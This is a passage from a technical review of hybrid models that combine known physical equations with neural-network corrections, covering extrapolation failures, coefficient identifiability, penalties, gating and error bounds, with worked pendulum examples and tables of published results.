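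where c is the upper limit on the loss and δ is the accepted probability that the average loss on the sample differs from its expected value by more than ε. With c = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 220 samples. With c = 0.5 it is about 55.

The savings depend on how good the physical model is. In one of their examples, the target is cos x − sin x and the physical model supplies cos x. The remainder, −sin x, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, compared with √2 for the target, and in their calculations it needed about 15% fewer segments. If the physical model had supplied −cos x instead, the remainder would have been 2 cos x − sin x, with a Lipschitz constant of √5, and the network's task would have been harder than with no physical model.

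Their argument that training also converges faster is less convincing. It relies on a theorem about how steeply the loss changes as the network's weights change, but their assumption is about how steeply the target changes with its input. The numerical example runs gradient descent on the two functions themselves instead of training networks to fit them. However, they did find faster training in an experiment with real networks.

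That experiment used recordings of cars following one another on a Swedish test track. Both models used three seconds of driving to predict the following car's acceleration 0.1 seconds later. The hybrid combined a standard car-following formula with a network, and the comparison model was the same kind of network alone. With 20 to 100 training samples, the hybrid was clearly more accurate. Beyond about 150 samples, the two had similar errors.

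None of these theorems applies outside the training domain. They assume a bounded domain and training examples drawn independently from one distribution, and they measure the expected error over that same distribution. They help explain why a hybrid needs less data, but they don't limit its error on a different kind of input. *Error Estimates and Convergence Analysis for Learning Mechanism--AI Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) is similarly restricted. Its main results concern a learned term that varies with time inside a known equation, and it keeps the initial state and the equation's own parameters fixed, so it doesn't cover a system that starts from a different state.

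### Tests on new starting states and parameters

Mouli and colleagues tested whether known physics helps a model predict a system that starts from an unfamiliar state. For the pendulum, they simulated 1,000 training trajectories, each released at an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. The 200 test pendulums started within about 6 degrees of upright. In a second test, the parameters for gravity and friction were also higher than any in training. Each model received the first third of a test trajectory and predicted the rest.

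The hybrid in this comparison was APHYNITY, a method that keeps the learned correction as small as possible while still fitting the data. Mouli and colleagues gave it the equation of a frictionless pendulum. One network estimated the strength of gravity from the first observations, and another supplied the missing friction, so the model was partly serial and partly parallel. The comparison also included a neural ODE, in which a network supplies the entire law of motion, and the researchers' own method, MetaPhysiCa.

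They ran similar tests on a predator-prey model with a tenth of the usual prey and on an epidemic model with ten times the usual number of susceptible people. The errors below are relative to the variation in the true trajectories, so always predicting the true average would give an error of 1.

| System | Model | Familiar conditions | New starting states | New starting states and parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
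| Pendulum | Neural ODE | 0.083 | 0.591 | 0.717 |
| Pendulum | APHYNITY | 0.097 | 0.970 | 1.159 |
| Pendulum | MetaPhysiCa | 0.049 | 0.070 | 0.181 |
| Predators and prey | Neural ODE | 0.193 | 1.056 | 0.969 |
| Predators and prey | APHYNITY | 0.421 | 3.937 | 1.281 |
| Predators and prey | MetaPhysiCa | 0.049 | 0.129 | 0.434 |
| Epidemic | Neural ODE | 0.005 | 1.139 | 1.073 |
| Epidemic | APHYNITY | 0.151 | 0.544 | 0.898 |
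| Epidemic | MetaPhysiCa | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.100 |

From new starting states, the hybrid had a larger average error than the neural ODE on two of the three systems. Its results also varied widely. On the pendulum, its error was 0.970 with a spread of 0.384, so the ranking there is uncertain. Still, a nearly complete equation did not make the hybrid accurate.

Mouli and colleagues trace the failure to both of the hybrid's networks. The correction network did poorly on unfamiliar angles and speeds, as neural networks usually do. The network that estimated the strength of gravity also received unfamiliar trajectories and often returned the wrong value. The gravity term then had the right form but the wrong size, so the known part of the model was no longer exact.

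The other two systems were harder for the hybrid because the equations it was given omitted the main effect, leaving it in the remainder. The epidemic equations assumed that the disease did not spread, and the predator-prey equations assumed that the species did not interact.

MetaPhysiCa selects a few terms from a list of polynomials and sines instead of learning a free-form correction. It keeps the selection fixed and refits the coefficients to the first observations of each test trajectory. It found the true equation in all three systems, but in each case the list could express that equation. Mouli and colleagues acknowledge that without suitable terms in the list, their method doesn't extrapolate properly either, although it still did better than the other methods.

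Hybrids did better in tests from 2026, but most of those tests stayed closer to the training data. *Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics* (2026) compared a hybrid with two purely learned models at predicting a chemical reaction's progress after the training data ended. Both purely learned models drifted away from the reference curve, one because it repeatedly fed its own small errors back into itself and the other because it had overestimated the reaction rate from the start. The hybrid, which placed a smaller learned term inside known balances, followed the curve. The test continued the same reaction, so it did not cover new starting conditions.

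*Scientific Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Vessel Power Prediction* (2026) adds a learned correction to the general relation between a ship's speed and the engine power it needs. The paper compares predictions for speeds from 8 to 17 knots and three wind directions, including combinations with little data. An ordinary network predicted too much power at high speeds and reacted too strongly to wind direction. Hybrids using three kinds of learned model gave steadier curves, but the comparison outside the well-sampled region was qualitative, so it doesn't show how large their errors were.

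A test with quadrotors had mixed results. When one drone flies below another, downwash from the upper drone pushes the lower one around. *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026) combined a simplified physical model of this downwash with a learned correction and tested it slightly outside the training data. The physical model had a deliberately wrong drag coefficient (0.3, versus 0.7 for the simulated drones). The combination still improved predictions overall, and the physical model helped most when the drones were close together. A network without the physical model sometimes predicted straight-line acceleration about as well, but was much worse at predicting rotation. At larger separations, however, adding the learned correction to the physical model made predictions of rotation slightly worse, possibly because the network had overfitted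 the turbulent air at close range.

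## Stopping the correction from relearning the known part

The pendulum's gravity term has so far come with its coefficient, 9.8, already known. Often a modeller knows only the form of an equation and has to estimate its coefficients from the same data that train the network. Suppose the pendulum model is

dv/dt = −a sin θ + N(θ, v)

and training chooses both a and the weights of N. With a = 9.8, the network has to supply only the drag. With a = 5, it has to supply the drag and a further −4.8 sin θ, which is a smooth function that a network learns easily. Both models can fit the training data perfectly, so the training error gives no reason to prefer either.

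The two models differ outside the training data, which stops at 37 degrees. At 90 degrees, the first model's gravity term is still exactly right. In the second model, the known term supplies a pull of 5 and the network has to supply the remaining 4.8, but its output no longer follows the sine law. The network adds about 6.4 if it follows its tangent from 37 degrees, or about 2.9 if it levels off there, so the total is 11.4 or 7.9 instead of 9.8.

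The same exchange is possible in any sum of a known part and a flexible one. Huang (2026), in *SJEPA*, writes it in one line. If F is the known part, c is the network and r is any function that can be moved from one to the other, then

F + c = (F + r) + (c − r)

and prediction error cannot determine how to divide the law between them. Statisticians call a coefficient identifiable if the data determine its value. As Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, explains, adding a flexible network can make a coefficient unidentifiable even if data on the known part alone would have determined it.

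Restricting the network's inputs sometimes prevents this, as it did for the drag network that received only the speed. But a modeller who doesn't know which variables the missing term depends on can't safely leave any out.

### The smallest correction that fits

APHYNITY, the hybrid that did poorly from new starting states in Mouli and colleagues' tests, makes the split unique by keeping the network's contribution small. Its inventors, Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, pose the problem as

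minimise ‖N‖ subject to dx/dt = F(x) + N(x) on the training trajectories

where ‖N‖² is the sum of the network's squared outputs at the training states. In the pendulum example, a = 5 fits the data but needs a larger correction than a = 9.8, so the method rejects it.

Yin and colleagues prove one condition for a smallest correction to exist and another for it to be unique. They can be pictured by treating each possible law of motion as a point and the known family (here, all the laws −a sin θ) as a set of points. The correction is the gap between the true law and whichever member of the family the method picks. A smallest correction exists if the family always has a nearest point to any given law. This can fail if the family excludes its own boundary. For example, no number below 1 is the nearest to 1. The smallest correction is unique if there is always exactly one nearest point. A circle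 fails this condition because all its points are equally near its centre. Lines and planes satisfy it, as does any family of sums of fixed terms with adjustable coefficients.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated damped wave, which loses energy as it travels, using a wave equation that left out the damping. When they fitted that equation alone, the estimated wave speed was off by 10.4%, because it had to compensate for the missing damping. With the smallest correction added, the error was 0.31%. On a simulated chemical reaction, the equation's coefficients were off by 6.39% on average when they simply added a network to the equation, and by 2.33% when they also kept the network's correction as small as possible.

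A unique split can still have the wrong coefficients, because the nearest member of the family also fits any part of the missing term that resembles the known one. Suppose a spring's true pull at displacement x is x − 0.5x³, and the modeller knows only that there is a term ax. If the training displacements are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the multiple of x closest to x³ is 0.6x. Making the correction as small as possible therefore gives a = 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, although the true coefficient is 1.

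This may explain one of Takeishi's results. On a spring of this kind (the Duffing oscillator), penalizing the size of the network's output left a typical error of 0.187 in the coefficient, compared with 0.013 for Takeishi's own method. That method searches for flat minima, where the network's weights can shift slightly without raising the training error much. The idea is that a wrong coefficient requires a complicated correction from the network, which only finely tuned weights can produce.

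On a damped pendulum, the size penalty gave the best coefficient of all the methods but the worst predictions. Compared with training without it, the error in the pendulum's frequency fell from 0.0199 to 0.0004, while the prediction error rose from 0.091 to 0.431. A result of Huang's suggests why. Suppose the known part is fixed and leaves a discrepancy d. A network that minimizes

(d − c)² + λc²

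returns c = d/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 and a missing drag of 0.4, it supplies only 0.2. APHYNITY reduces this shrinkage by steadily raising the weight on the data error during training. Takeishi suggests another remedy, which is to fix the coefficient once training has found it and then retrain the network without the penalty.

Takeishi also warns that none of these methods is sure to find the correct coefficient without specific assumptions about how the data arose, and that there is still no general theory of when hybrid models are identifiable. *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (2026) similarly notes that several hybrids that generate data from hidden variables restrain the network, but that nobody had proved this makes the split identifiable.

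### When a penalty selects the known terms

Sometimes the modeller doesn't even know the form of the equation and instead supplies a library of candidate terms, such as polynomials and sines. A common way to choose among them is to add a sparsity penalty, μ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), to the training loss, where each w is the coefficient of one term. The penalty drives the coefficients of unhelpful terms to zero, but it also shrinks those of useful terms.

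Richter and Kilbertus (2026), in *OrthoReg*, prove that this shrinkage can defeat the smallest-correction approach even when the library contains the whole true law. In their counterexample, the true law is φ₁ + φ₂, the sum of two library terms. On the training data, the average of each term's square is 1 and the average of their product is 0, so neither term can stand in for the other. The loss is

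average of (φ₁ + φ₂ − w₁φ₁ − w₂φ₂ − N)² + λ₂ · average of N² + μ(|w₁| + |w₂|)

The right answer is w₁ = w₂ = 1, with nothing left for the network. Now set λ₂ = 1 and μ = 0.5. Whatever value w a coefficient takes, the network fills half of the gap 1 − w, by the same formula as Huang's, and the other half remains as error. Each half adds ((1 − w)/2)² to the loss, so the total cost of each term is

(1 − w)²/2 + 0.5w

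This is 0.5 at the correct value, w = 1, but reaches its minimum of 0.375 at w = 0.5, so each coefficient shrinks from 1 to 0.5. The network relearns 0.25 of each term, and the remaining 0.25 is error. Outside the data, the symbolic component supplies only half of the true law.

Training the network afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Fitting the symbolic terms first with the same sparsity penalty shrinks their coefficients to 0.75, and an unrestricted network then learns the missing 0.25 of each. Some methods for discovering equations remove this shrinkage by refitting the selected coefficients without the penalty. The counterexample applies to methods that keep the shrunken values.

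### Penalizing the overlap

Richter and Kilbertus replace the penalty on the network's size with a penalty on its overlap with the library:

λ · Σⱼ (average of N · φⱼ)²

The average is over the training inputs. It is zero when the network's output is orthogonal to the term φⱼ, meaning their products sum to zero over the data. Control engineers had already used this idea with physical models whose terms were fixed in advance. *Physics-Guided Neural Networks for Feedforward Control* (2022) describes a penalty on whatever part of the network's output the physical model could have produced. *Unifying Model-Based and Neural Network Feedforward* (2022) shows that such a penalty makes the physical coefficients unique, although the network's parameters may remain undetermined.

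In the counterexample, an overlap penalty with λ = 100 gives coefficients of about 0.75 and leaves the network only 0.0025 of each term. The two parts still add up to 0.75 of the true law, so the fit to the training data is no better, but the symbolic component now supplies nearly all of that 0.75, including outside the data. A size penalty of 100 would have had the same effect on these two terms, but it would also have cut the network's share of any effect missing from the library to about 1%. The overlap penalty doesn't penalize effects that are orthogonal to the library.

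Richter and Kilbertus tested the method, which they call OrthoReg, on a simulated damped pendulum with three extra forces that the library could not express exactly. They compared it with the library alone and with a hybrid that penalized the network's size. Errors are relative to the size of the true values, so always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

| Test | Error in | Unit | Library alone | Size penalty | OrthoReg |
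|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | Rate of change | 0.01 | 1.27 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Familiar conditions | State | probably 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 3.65 |
| New starting states | State | 1 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| All parameters 20% higher | Rate of change | 100 | 34.00 | 7.90 | 0.02 |

The paper's main table gives 100 as the unit for both rows on familiar conditions, but its other tables list the same rate-of-change errors with a unit of 0.01. The main table is probably missing a minus sign in the exponent for the rate-of-change row, and probably for the state row too.

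The largest improvement is on the last test, where the error fell from about 790 with the size penalty to about 2 with OrthoReg. (The paper reports these as 7.90 and 0.02 in units of 100, but another of its tables gives 218 and 2.45 for the same test.) The remaining error is still worse than that of a model that always predicts zero. From new starting states, all three models had errors close to 1, so none of them was useful. On familiar conditions, OrthoReg's state error was about twelve times that of the size-penalized hybrid.

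OrthoReg was better than the other two models at finding the right terms. Richter and Kilbertus scored each model's selection from 0 to 1, where 1 means it selected exactly the true library terms. OrthoReg scored 0.93, the size-penalized hybrid 0.61 and the library alone 0.43. Part of OrthoReg's lead over the other hybrid may come from its sparsity penalty, which is three times as heavy in the listed settings, since a heavier penalty tends to select fewer terms. OrthoReg's advantages faded quickly when the researchers added measurement noise.

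They also repeated Göring and colleagues' two-valley test, training on one valley and predicting motion in the other. OrthoReg had the lowest average error, 4.93, compared with 7.46 for the size penalty and 11.03 for the library alone, but predicting zero would again have been better than all three.

These results are less surprising given that orthogonality holds only on the training inputs. Suppose the library term is x and the training inputs lie between −1 and 1. A network can be orthogonal to x there and still return −3 at x = 3, which cancels the known term. Richter and Kilbertus don't prove that orthogonality carries over to new inputs, even ones from the training distribution, since the penalty measures the overlap on the same inputs used to fit the network. Their guarantee also covers only sums, so it doesn't apply to a network that takes the symbolic component's output as its input.

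### Anchoring the physical parameters

A more direct approach is to keep the physical coefficients close to the values they would have without a network. Bolderman, Butler and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-guided neural networks for feedforward control with input-to-state-stability guarantees*, did this for an industrial linear motor from a machine that makes computer chips. Their controller calculates in advance the force needed for a planned movement:

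force = m · acceleration + f₁ · speed + f₂ · (direction of motion) + N

The first three terms describe the moving mass and two kinds of friction. When the researchers trained the physical terms and the network together on the data error alone, the two competed, and the network produced needlessly large outputs. So they first fitted m, f₁ and f₂ without the network, then trained the full model with a penalty for moving away from those values. The network then added only a modest amount to the physical terms.

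They prove that, under three assumptions, this training recovers both the anchored coefficients and the correct total force throughout the motor's operating range. The first two are that the network can express what the physics leaves out and that training finds the best possible fit. The third is that any two networks that differ somewhere in the operating range also differ on the training data. This means that the data determine the network everywhere the motor will run, so the proof assumes there is no extrapolation problem. If fitting an incomplete equation alone gives a biased estimate, as fitting the wave equation did for the wave speed, the penalty also preserves that bias.

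On the real motor, the hybrid roughly halved the average positioning error of the purely physical controller on most planned movements. The training data covered positions only up to about 0.1 metres from the centre. On a planned movement out to 0.15 metres, the physical controller worked as well as before, but the hybrid's force was badly wrong, even though its physical coefficients were anchored. The researchers improved its performance there by adding another training penalty that pulled the hybrid's output toward the physical model's at chosen points outside the data.

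## Limiting the correction far from the data

Bolderman and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they modelled the motor's friction alone. The physical model extrapolated well but missed how friction varied with position, while a network captured that variation but extrapolated poorly. An obvious remedy is to use the network near the data and limit its influence elsewhere. Samadi and Schuppert list validity-domain rules among the standard designs for hybrid models. These rules adjust the learned part when an input falls outside the training data.

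A rule that limits the correction far from the data helps if the known equation is more accurate there without the correction. For the pendulum at 6 metres per second, the equation is more accurate with it. A correction that follows its tangent beyond 2 metres per second is wrong by 1.6 at that speed, while the frictionless equation alone is wrong by the whole drag, 3.6.

### Capping the size

The simplest restriction is a cap, c, on the size of the correction:

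capped correction = max(−c, min(c, N(x)))

If the known equation is fixed and the network's correction is limited to size c, the hybrid model's rate of change stays within c of the known equation's on every input, whatever the network's weights. This guarantees a property of the model but doesn't bound its error, because the true rate of change may differ from the known equation's by more than c.

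A natural cap for the pendulum is 0.4, the largest drag in the training data. At speed 6, this cap limits the correction to 0.4 and doubles the error from 1.6 to 3.2. Switching the correction off above speed 2 raises the error to 3.6. The predicted height of the swing is also most accurate with the uncapped correction and least accurate with the correction switched off.

The restrained models are more predictable, because anyone can calculate in advance how far they can depart from the frictionless equation. Here they are also less accurate than the tangent, because the true drag keeps growing and the tangent also grows. If the drag levelled off at 0.4, which would also fit the training data, the capped model would be exactly right and the tangent would be 1.6 too high.

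### Fading the correction out

A gentler rule multiplies the correction by a weight η that is 1 near the data and falls to 0 far away:

dx/dt = f(x) + η(x) · N(x)

Suppose η falls linearly from 1 at speed 2 to 0 at speed 4. At speed 3 the tangent correction is 0.8, close to the true 0.9, but fading halves it to 0.4. From speed 4 upwards the model predicts no drag on the weight, which is wrong even though the correction and the known equation are each reasonable by themselves.

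Fading is more useful when an unrestrained correction would make the model unstable. *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection* (Sanford, Clark and colleagues, 2022) used a network to nudge each column of atmosphere in a climate model with grid cells about 200 km wide toward the behaviour of a simulation with a 3 km grid. When the network corrected winds as well as temperature and humidity, the coarser model crashed after 38 days, after the upper atmosphere over the tropics had become too warm. The tropics were already among the hottest regions, so these columns were probably hotter than anything in the training data. The network kept correcting them, and their temperatures eventually rose uncontrollably. *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model* (2022) had reported a similar failure, in which wind corrections made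 temperature errors grow quickly within the first seven days.

Sanford and colleagues added a gate that set η to 0 for unfamiliar columns. It gave each column x a score,

Σ αᵢ · exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

where the xᵢ are selected training columns and the αᵢ are fitted weights. The score is high when x resembles many of them. The gate turned the correction off whenever the score was lower than that of every training column. They also tried a cruder gate, a bounding box, which accepted any column whose temperature at each height lay within the training range.

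| Model | Temperature error (°C) | Rainfall error (mm/day) |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse model alone | 2.09 | 1.78 |
| Correction with winds, no gate (38 days only) | 2.43 | 3.39 |
| Correction with winds, bounding box | 5.15 | 3.57 |
| Correction with winds, similarity gate | 1.53 | 1.24 |
| Correction without winds, no gate | 1.86 | 1.43 |
| Correction without winds, similarity gate | 1.97 | 1.49 |

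The best gate, which used temperature and humidity, switched off the correction in about half of the columns. The bounding box prevented the crash but more than doubled the coarse model's temperature error. It checks each height separately, so it accepts unusual combinations of ordinary temperatures. The correction without winds was already stable, and gating it made the results slightly worse, as with the pendulum. Replacing the on-off switch with a gradual weight made little difference. Training and testing both used a one-year fine-grid simulation, so the results show that a gate can stop runaway errors but not that it helps in a new climate.

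Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, did without a separate detector. Their network predicts how the atmosphere's convection changes temperature, moisture and wind, and also predicts its own error. The climate model then blends its output with that of a conventional convection scheme:

output = λ · network + (1 − λ) · conventional scheme

The weight λ depends on q, the percentile of the predicted error among examples held back from training. It is 1 when q is below a lower threshold p₀ and 0 when q is above an upper threshold p₁. In between,

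λ = 1 − (q − p₀)/(p₁ − p₀)

With thresholds at the 20th and 60th percentiles, a predicted error at the 40th percentile gives the network and the conventional scheme equal weight. Several blended versions outperformed the conventional scheme on measures such as rainfall statistics. Blended models ran stably for 20 years, but the network also did this without blending after the researchers added noise to its training inputs. The stable runs therefore do not show that blending was necessary.

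The predicted error is a network output and can also be wrong outside the data. Heuer and colleagues accept that a separate detector like Sanford and colleagues' might be more reliable there, although Rocha and colleagues report a test in which distance-based measures ranked distant inputs backwards. Heuer and colleagues also point out that in long climate projections, the network may become less confident as the climate changes, and the conventional scheme may take over more often. Because the network and the conventional scheme have different biases, this shift could alter the simulated response to climate change.

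### A correction that returns to zero

A Gaussian process is a method of fitting functions that can have this fading built in. Rozalén Sarmiento, Kochankovski and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes*, give its prediction at a new input x as

m(x) + k(x)ᵀ (K + Σ)⁻¹ (y − m)

Here m(x) is the known equation's prediction, and y − m contains its errors on the training data. The vector k(x) holds the similarity of x to each training input, K holds the similarities among the training inputs, and Σ describes the measurement noise. A common choice of similarity is ρ · exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Far from the data, every entry of k(x) approaches zero, so the correction does too, and the combined prediction approaches m(x).

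For the pendulum, take a single noise-free measurement, a drag of 0.4 at speed 2, and set ℓ = 1. The correction is then

0.4 · exp(−(v − 2)²/2)

This gives 0.24 at speed 3 and about 0.0001 at speed 6, where the error is again 3.6.

A Gaussian process also gives a standard deviation for each prediction. This grows with distance from the data but levels off at √ρ, which is usually fitted to the training data. If √ρ is 0.4, the true drag at speed 6 is nine standard deviations from the prediction. The larger standard deviation there indicates that the prediction is less certain, but it greatly understates the error.

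Results are better when the known equation is a good approximation. Rozalén Sarmiento and colleagues predicted the masses of atomic nuclei using a textbook formula that treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid. They trained on nuclei measured by 2012 and tested on later measurements of isotopes outside each element's earlier range. Their best model had a typical error of 355 keV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass). The same model with a constant in place of the formula had an error of 507 keV, and the best model with a constant had an error of 454 keV. On held-out nuclei from the 2012 data, the formula made little difference, and the errors were 189 and 197 keV. However, two other models that used the formula had errors of 520 and 776 keV on the new isotopes. Returning to known physics therefore did not reliably beat returning to a constant, and the choice of similarity function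 also mattered.

The known equation can also be a poor fallback. In *Mixing Data-Driven and Physics-Based Constitutive Models using Uncertainty-Driven Phase Fields*, Storm, Sun and colleagues (2025) added a Gaussian process to the law of linear elasticity, in which stress is proportional to strain (the relative stretch). Their simulated material yields (deforms permanently) at a stress of no more than about 65 megapascals. Under a simple pull that stretches the material by 10%, the elastic law gives 313 megapascals. Trained on only ten loading curves, the corrected elastic law failed to capture the yielding of a test specimen.

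Storm and colleagues therefore used the Gaussian process's standard deviation U to decide when to call the full material model:

stress = (1 − φ) · corrected elastic law + φ · full model

In the simplest version, φ is U minus a chosen threshold, limited to the range from 0 to 1. The main version also smooths φ across neighbouring points of the material, which made the calculation more stable. The mixture followed the full model closely, but it requires an accurate full model to fall back on. It can also miss unfamiliar situations that do not show up in the inputs. Stress during unloading depends on how the material was loaded earlier, but the Gaussian process receives only the current strain, so it can predict the wrong stress with low uncertainty when that strain is familiar.

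### Staying close to a reference model

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints*, use a network to predict a system's next state but keep the prediction close to that of a reference model M, which can be a program that the modeller can run but not inspect. Because M can be run on any input, they add inputs for which they have no measurements, such as a parked car with no throttle. An algorithm called neural gas then picks several hundred to a few thousand representative inputs, called memories. These divide the input space into cells, each containing the inputs closest to one memory.

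In each cell, the researchers run M on sampled inputs and record the lowest and highest value of each output, Lo and Up. The final prediction is

Lo + s(N(x)) · (Up − Lo)

where s is the sigmoid function, which always lies between 0 and 1. If M changes by at most L per unit of change in the input, the prediction differs from M's by at most L times the width of the cell. The sampling may miss M's true extremes, but this only narrows the permitted range and does not break the guarantee. More memories give smaller cells and a tighter limit. The proof requires each cell to be bounded, so the guarantee ends at the edge of the region that the designer has covered.

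How much the limit helps depends on the reference model. For the pendulum, suppose the reference includes a drag of 0.08v², which is 20% too low, and one cell covers speeds from 5.5 to 6.5. The reference drag in that cell runs from 2.42 to 3.38, so whatever the network returns, the predicted drag at speed 6 is too low by between 0.22 and 1.18. This error is smaller than the unrestricted tangent's. With a frictionless reference, the limit permits only zero drag, and the error is 3.6.

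Sridhar and colleagues also prove that the restriction costs little accuracy under certain assumptions. If the unrestricted network is within ε of the truth everywhere, the restricted one is within

2ε + α · (width of the largest cell)

where α is the network's greatest rate of change. Their theorem analyses a version that projects the network's output onto the permitted range. It assumes that the true system stays close to M, and training data cannot confirm the value of ε outside the region they cover.

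In tests on simulated systems, an ordinary network and one trained with a penalty both predicted that a parked car would drift away, while the restricted networks predicted that it would stay almost still. On average, the restricted networks' departure from the reference, a simple car model, was about 10,000 times smaller, with similar or slightly higher error on the driving data. For drones, the departure was up to a million times smaller.

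The third test was an artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. The reference was a simple model in which more insulin always lowers blood glucose. The researchers raised the insulin in test cases and measured how much the predicted glucose wrongly increased.

| Network | Largest wrong increase | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.84 | 1.315 |
| Trained with a penalty | 3.81 | 1.245 |
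| Restricted, 1,000 memories | 0.92 | 0.0092 |
| Restricted, 2,000 memories | 0.18 | 0.0026 |

Some violations remained because the guarantee limits how far the prediction can be from the reference, not whether it rises or falls with insulin. Within a cell, the network can still raise its glucose prediction when insulin rises.

### An error bound from a known rate of change

To limit the distance to the truth, the modeller needs to know how fast the true remainder r can change. Let d be the distance from a new input x to the nearest training input, and let e be the correction's error at that training input. Between the two inputs, the correction changes by at most L_N · d and the remainder by at most L_r · d, where L_N and L_r are their greatest rates of change. In the worst case they move in opposite directions, so

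|N(x) − r(x)| ≤ e + (L_N + L_r) · d

At speeds up to 6, the true drag grows by at most 1.2 per metre per second, and the tangent correction grows by 0.4. The distance from the data is 4 and the training error is close to zero, so the bound is about (0.4 + 1.2) × 4 = 6.4. The actual error is 1.6. The bound is loose because the correction and the drag both rise, and because the drag grows at its greatest rate only at speed 6.

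The same reasoning applies to the restrained corrections. The capped correction is constant beyond speed 2, so its rate of change there is zero. If the correction is switched off instead, the error starts at 0.4, the whole drag at speed 2.

| Correction above speed 2 | Error bound at speed 6 | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Capped at 0.4 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Switched off | 5.2 | 3.6 |

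The cap gives the smallest bound on the worst-case error, but its actual error is twice the tangent's because it removes a rise in the correction that happened to be right.

The correction's rate can in principle be computed from its weights, though this is difficult for large networks. The remainder's rate has to come from knowledge of the system. For example, an engineer might know that the drag has the form kv², with k no greater than 0.15. The drag's rate at speeds up to 6 is then at most 2 × 0.15 × 6 = 1.8, and the bound for the tangent correction is 8.8.

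Data alone cannot supply this rate. The slope between two measurements shows that the remainder changes at least that fast somewhere, but it doesn't limit how fast the remainder changes elsewhere. The steepest slope in the pendulum's training data is 0.4. Using that as the greatest rate would bound the capped correction's error at 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, which is half the actual error.

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) uses a tighter version of the bound, based on how fast the model's error changes. For the tangent correction, this rate is at most 0.8 up to speed 6, which halves the bound to 3.2. But the error is close to zero throughout the training data, so a rate estimated there would also be near zero and would predict almost no error at speed 6.

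Knuth and colleagues avoid this problem by staying near the data. They define a trusted domain, all points within a set distance of selected training points, and take further measurements inside it. They estimate the greatest rate from the steepest slopes in many random batches of these measurements, then add a safety margin. The guarantee is probabilistic, and they note that the rate may be larger outside the domain. A planner then chooses only routes that keep the robot inside the domain. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) refines the method by letting the bound grow with distance from the training points, so that the planner can favour regions where the model is more accurate.

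In one of Knuth and colleagues' simulations, the bound was 0.215, and the system never strayed more than 0.199 from its planned route. With a planner that ignored the trusted domain, it strayed by as much as 15.2.

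## Projecting outputs onto known constraints

The error bounds in the last section require a limit on how fast the missing term can change, which modellers rarely know. They more often know an equation the outputs must satisfy. Suppose two connected tanks hold 10 litres of water in total, and a network predicts how much is in each. The two predictions should add up to 10. The modeller can penalize other totals during training or correct every prediction when the model runs.

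### What a penalty leaves open

Physics-informed networks, as noted earlier, include the known equation only as a penalty. Their training loss is typically

loss = α · (average squared error in the starting and boundary values) + β · (average squared violation of the equation)

The training program computes the second average over a chosen set of places and times. A low average at those points does not limit how large the violation can be anywhere else.

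In *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023) trained networks on four equations for times from 0 to 0.5 and tested them up to time 1. The networks made almost no error during the training period. After it, both the error and the violation of the equation grew exponentially for all four equations. Once the networks fit the training period well, more layers, more training points and longer training made no difference at later times.

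The size of the error still depended on the equation. For two equations that describe diffusion, the predictions at time 1 were nearly right. The predictions were much worse for Burgers' equation (a simple model of fluid flow) and the Allen–Cahn equation (which describes how a mixture separates). Fesser and colleagues broke each solution down into waves of different lengths. In the diffusion problems, the waves weakened over time but their relative strengths stayed the same, while in the other two problems their relative strengths changed. The networks extrapolated well on an artificial problem with many short waves whose relative strengths stayed fixed, so short waves alone were not the cause of the error. Training first on a wider family of equations cut the extrapolation error by up to 82% but did not guarantee a limit on it. The damped-spring network described earlier failed in the same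 way.

A modeller who knows which later times matter can add penalty points there, because the penalty needs no measurements. This helps, but training still only lowers the average penalty over a finite number of points.

Penalizing constraint violations can even make predictions worse. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested them from −2 to 2. They knew that the function avoided certain regions throughout the test interval. A plain network had a mean squared error of 1.85, compared with 2.36 for a network penalized for entering those regions. The penalized network's largest violation was also bigger (3.70 versus 3.16). Their own network, which enforces the constraints on every output, had an error of 0.16 and no violations. Much of that improvement probably came from the information the constraints gave about the function where there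 were no data.

### The nearest permitted output

The usual correction is projection onto the nearest permitted output. If the constraints are linear equations, written Ay = b with y the list of outputs, the projected output is

p = y − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Ay − b)

Here Ay − b is the violation, and the factor in front of it spreads the correction over the outputs. The formula works only if none of the equations follows from the others. For the tanks, A is the row (1, 1) and b is 10. If the network predicts 7 and 5 litres, the violation is 2 and AAᵀ is also 2, so the formula subtracts 1 from each output and returns (6, 4).

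This correction never increases the error if the true answer satisfies the constraint. The proof works for any convex set of permitted outputs, meaning a set that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Let t be the true answer, y the network's output and p the nearest permitted point to y. Take a small step from p toward t, to the point p + s(t − p) with s between 0 and 1. Convexity makes this point permitted, so it can't be closer to y than p is:

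‖y − p − s(t − p)‖² ≥ ‖y − p‖²

Expand the left side, cancel ‖y − p‖² and divide by s:

−2(y − p)·(t − p) + s‖t − p‖² ≥ 0

As s shrinks to zero, this leaves (y − p)·(t − p) ≤ 0. Now write y − t as (y − p) + (p − t) and square it:

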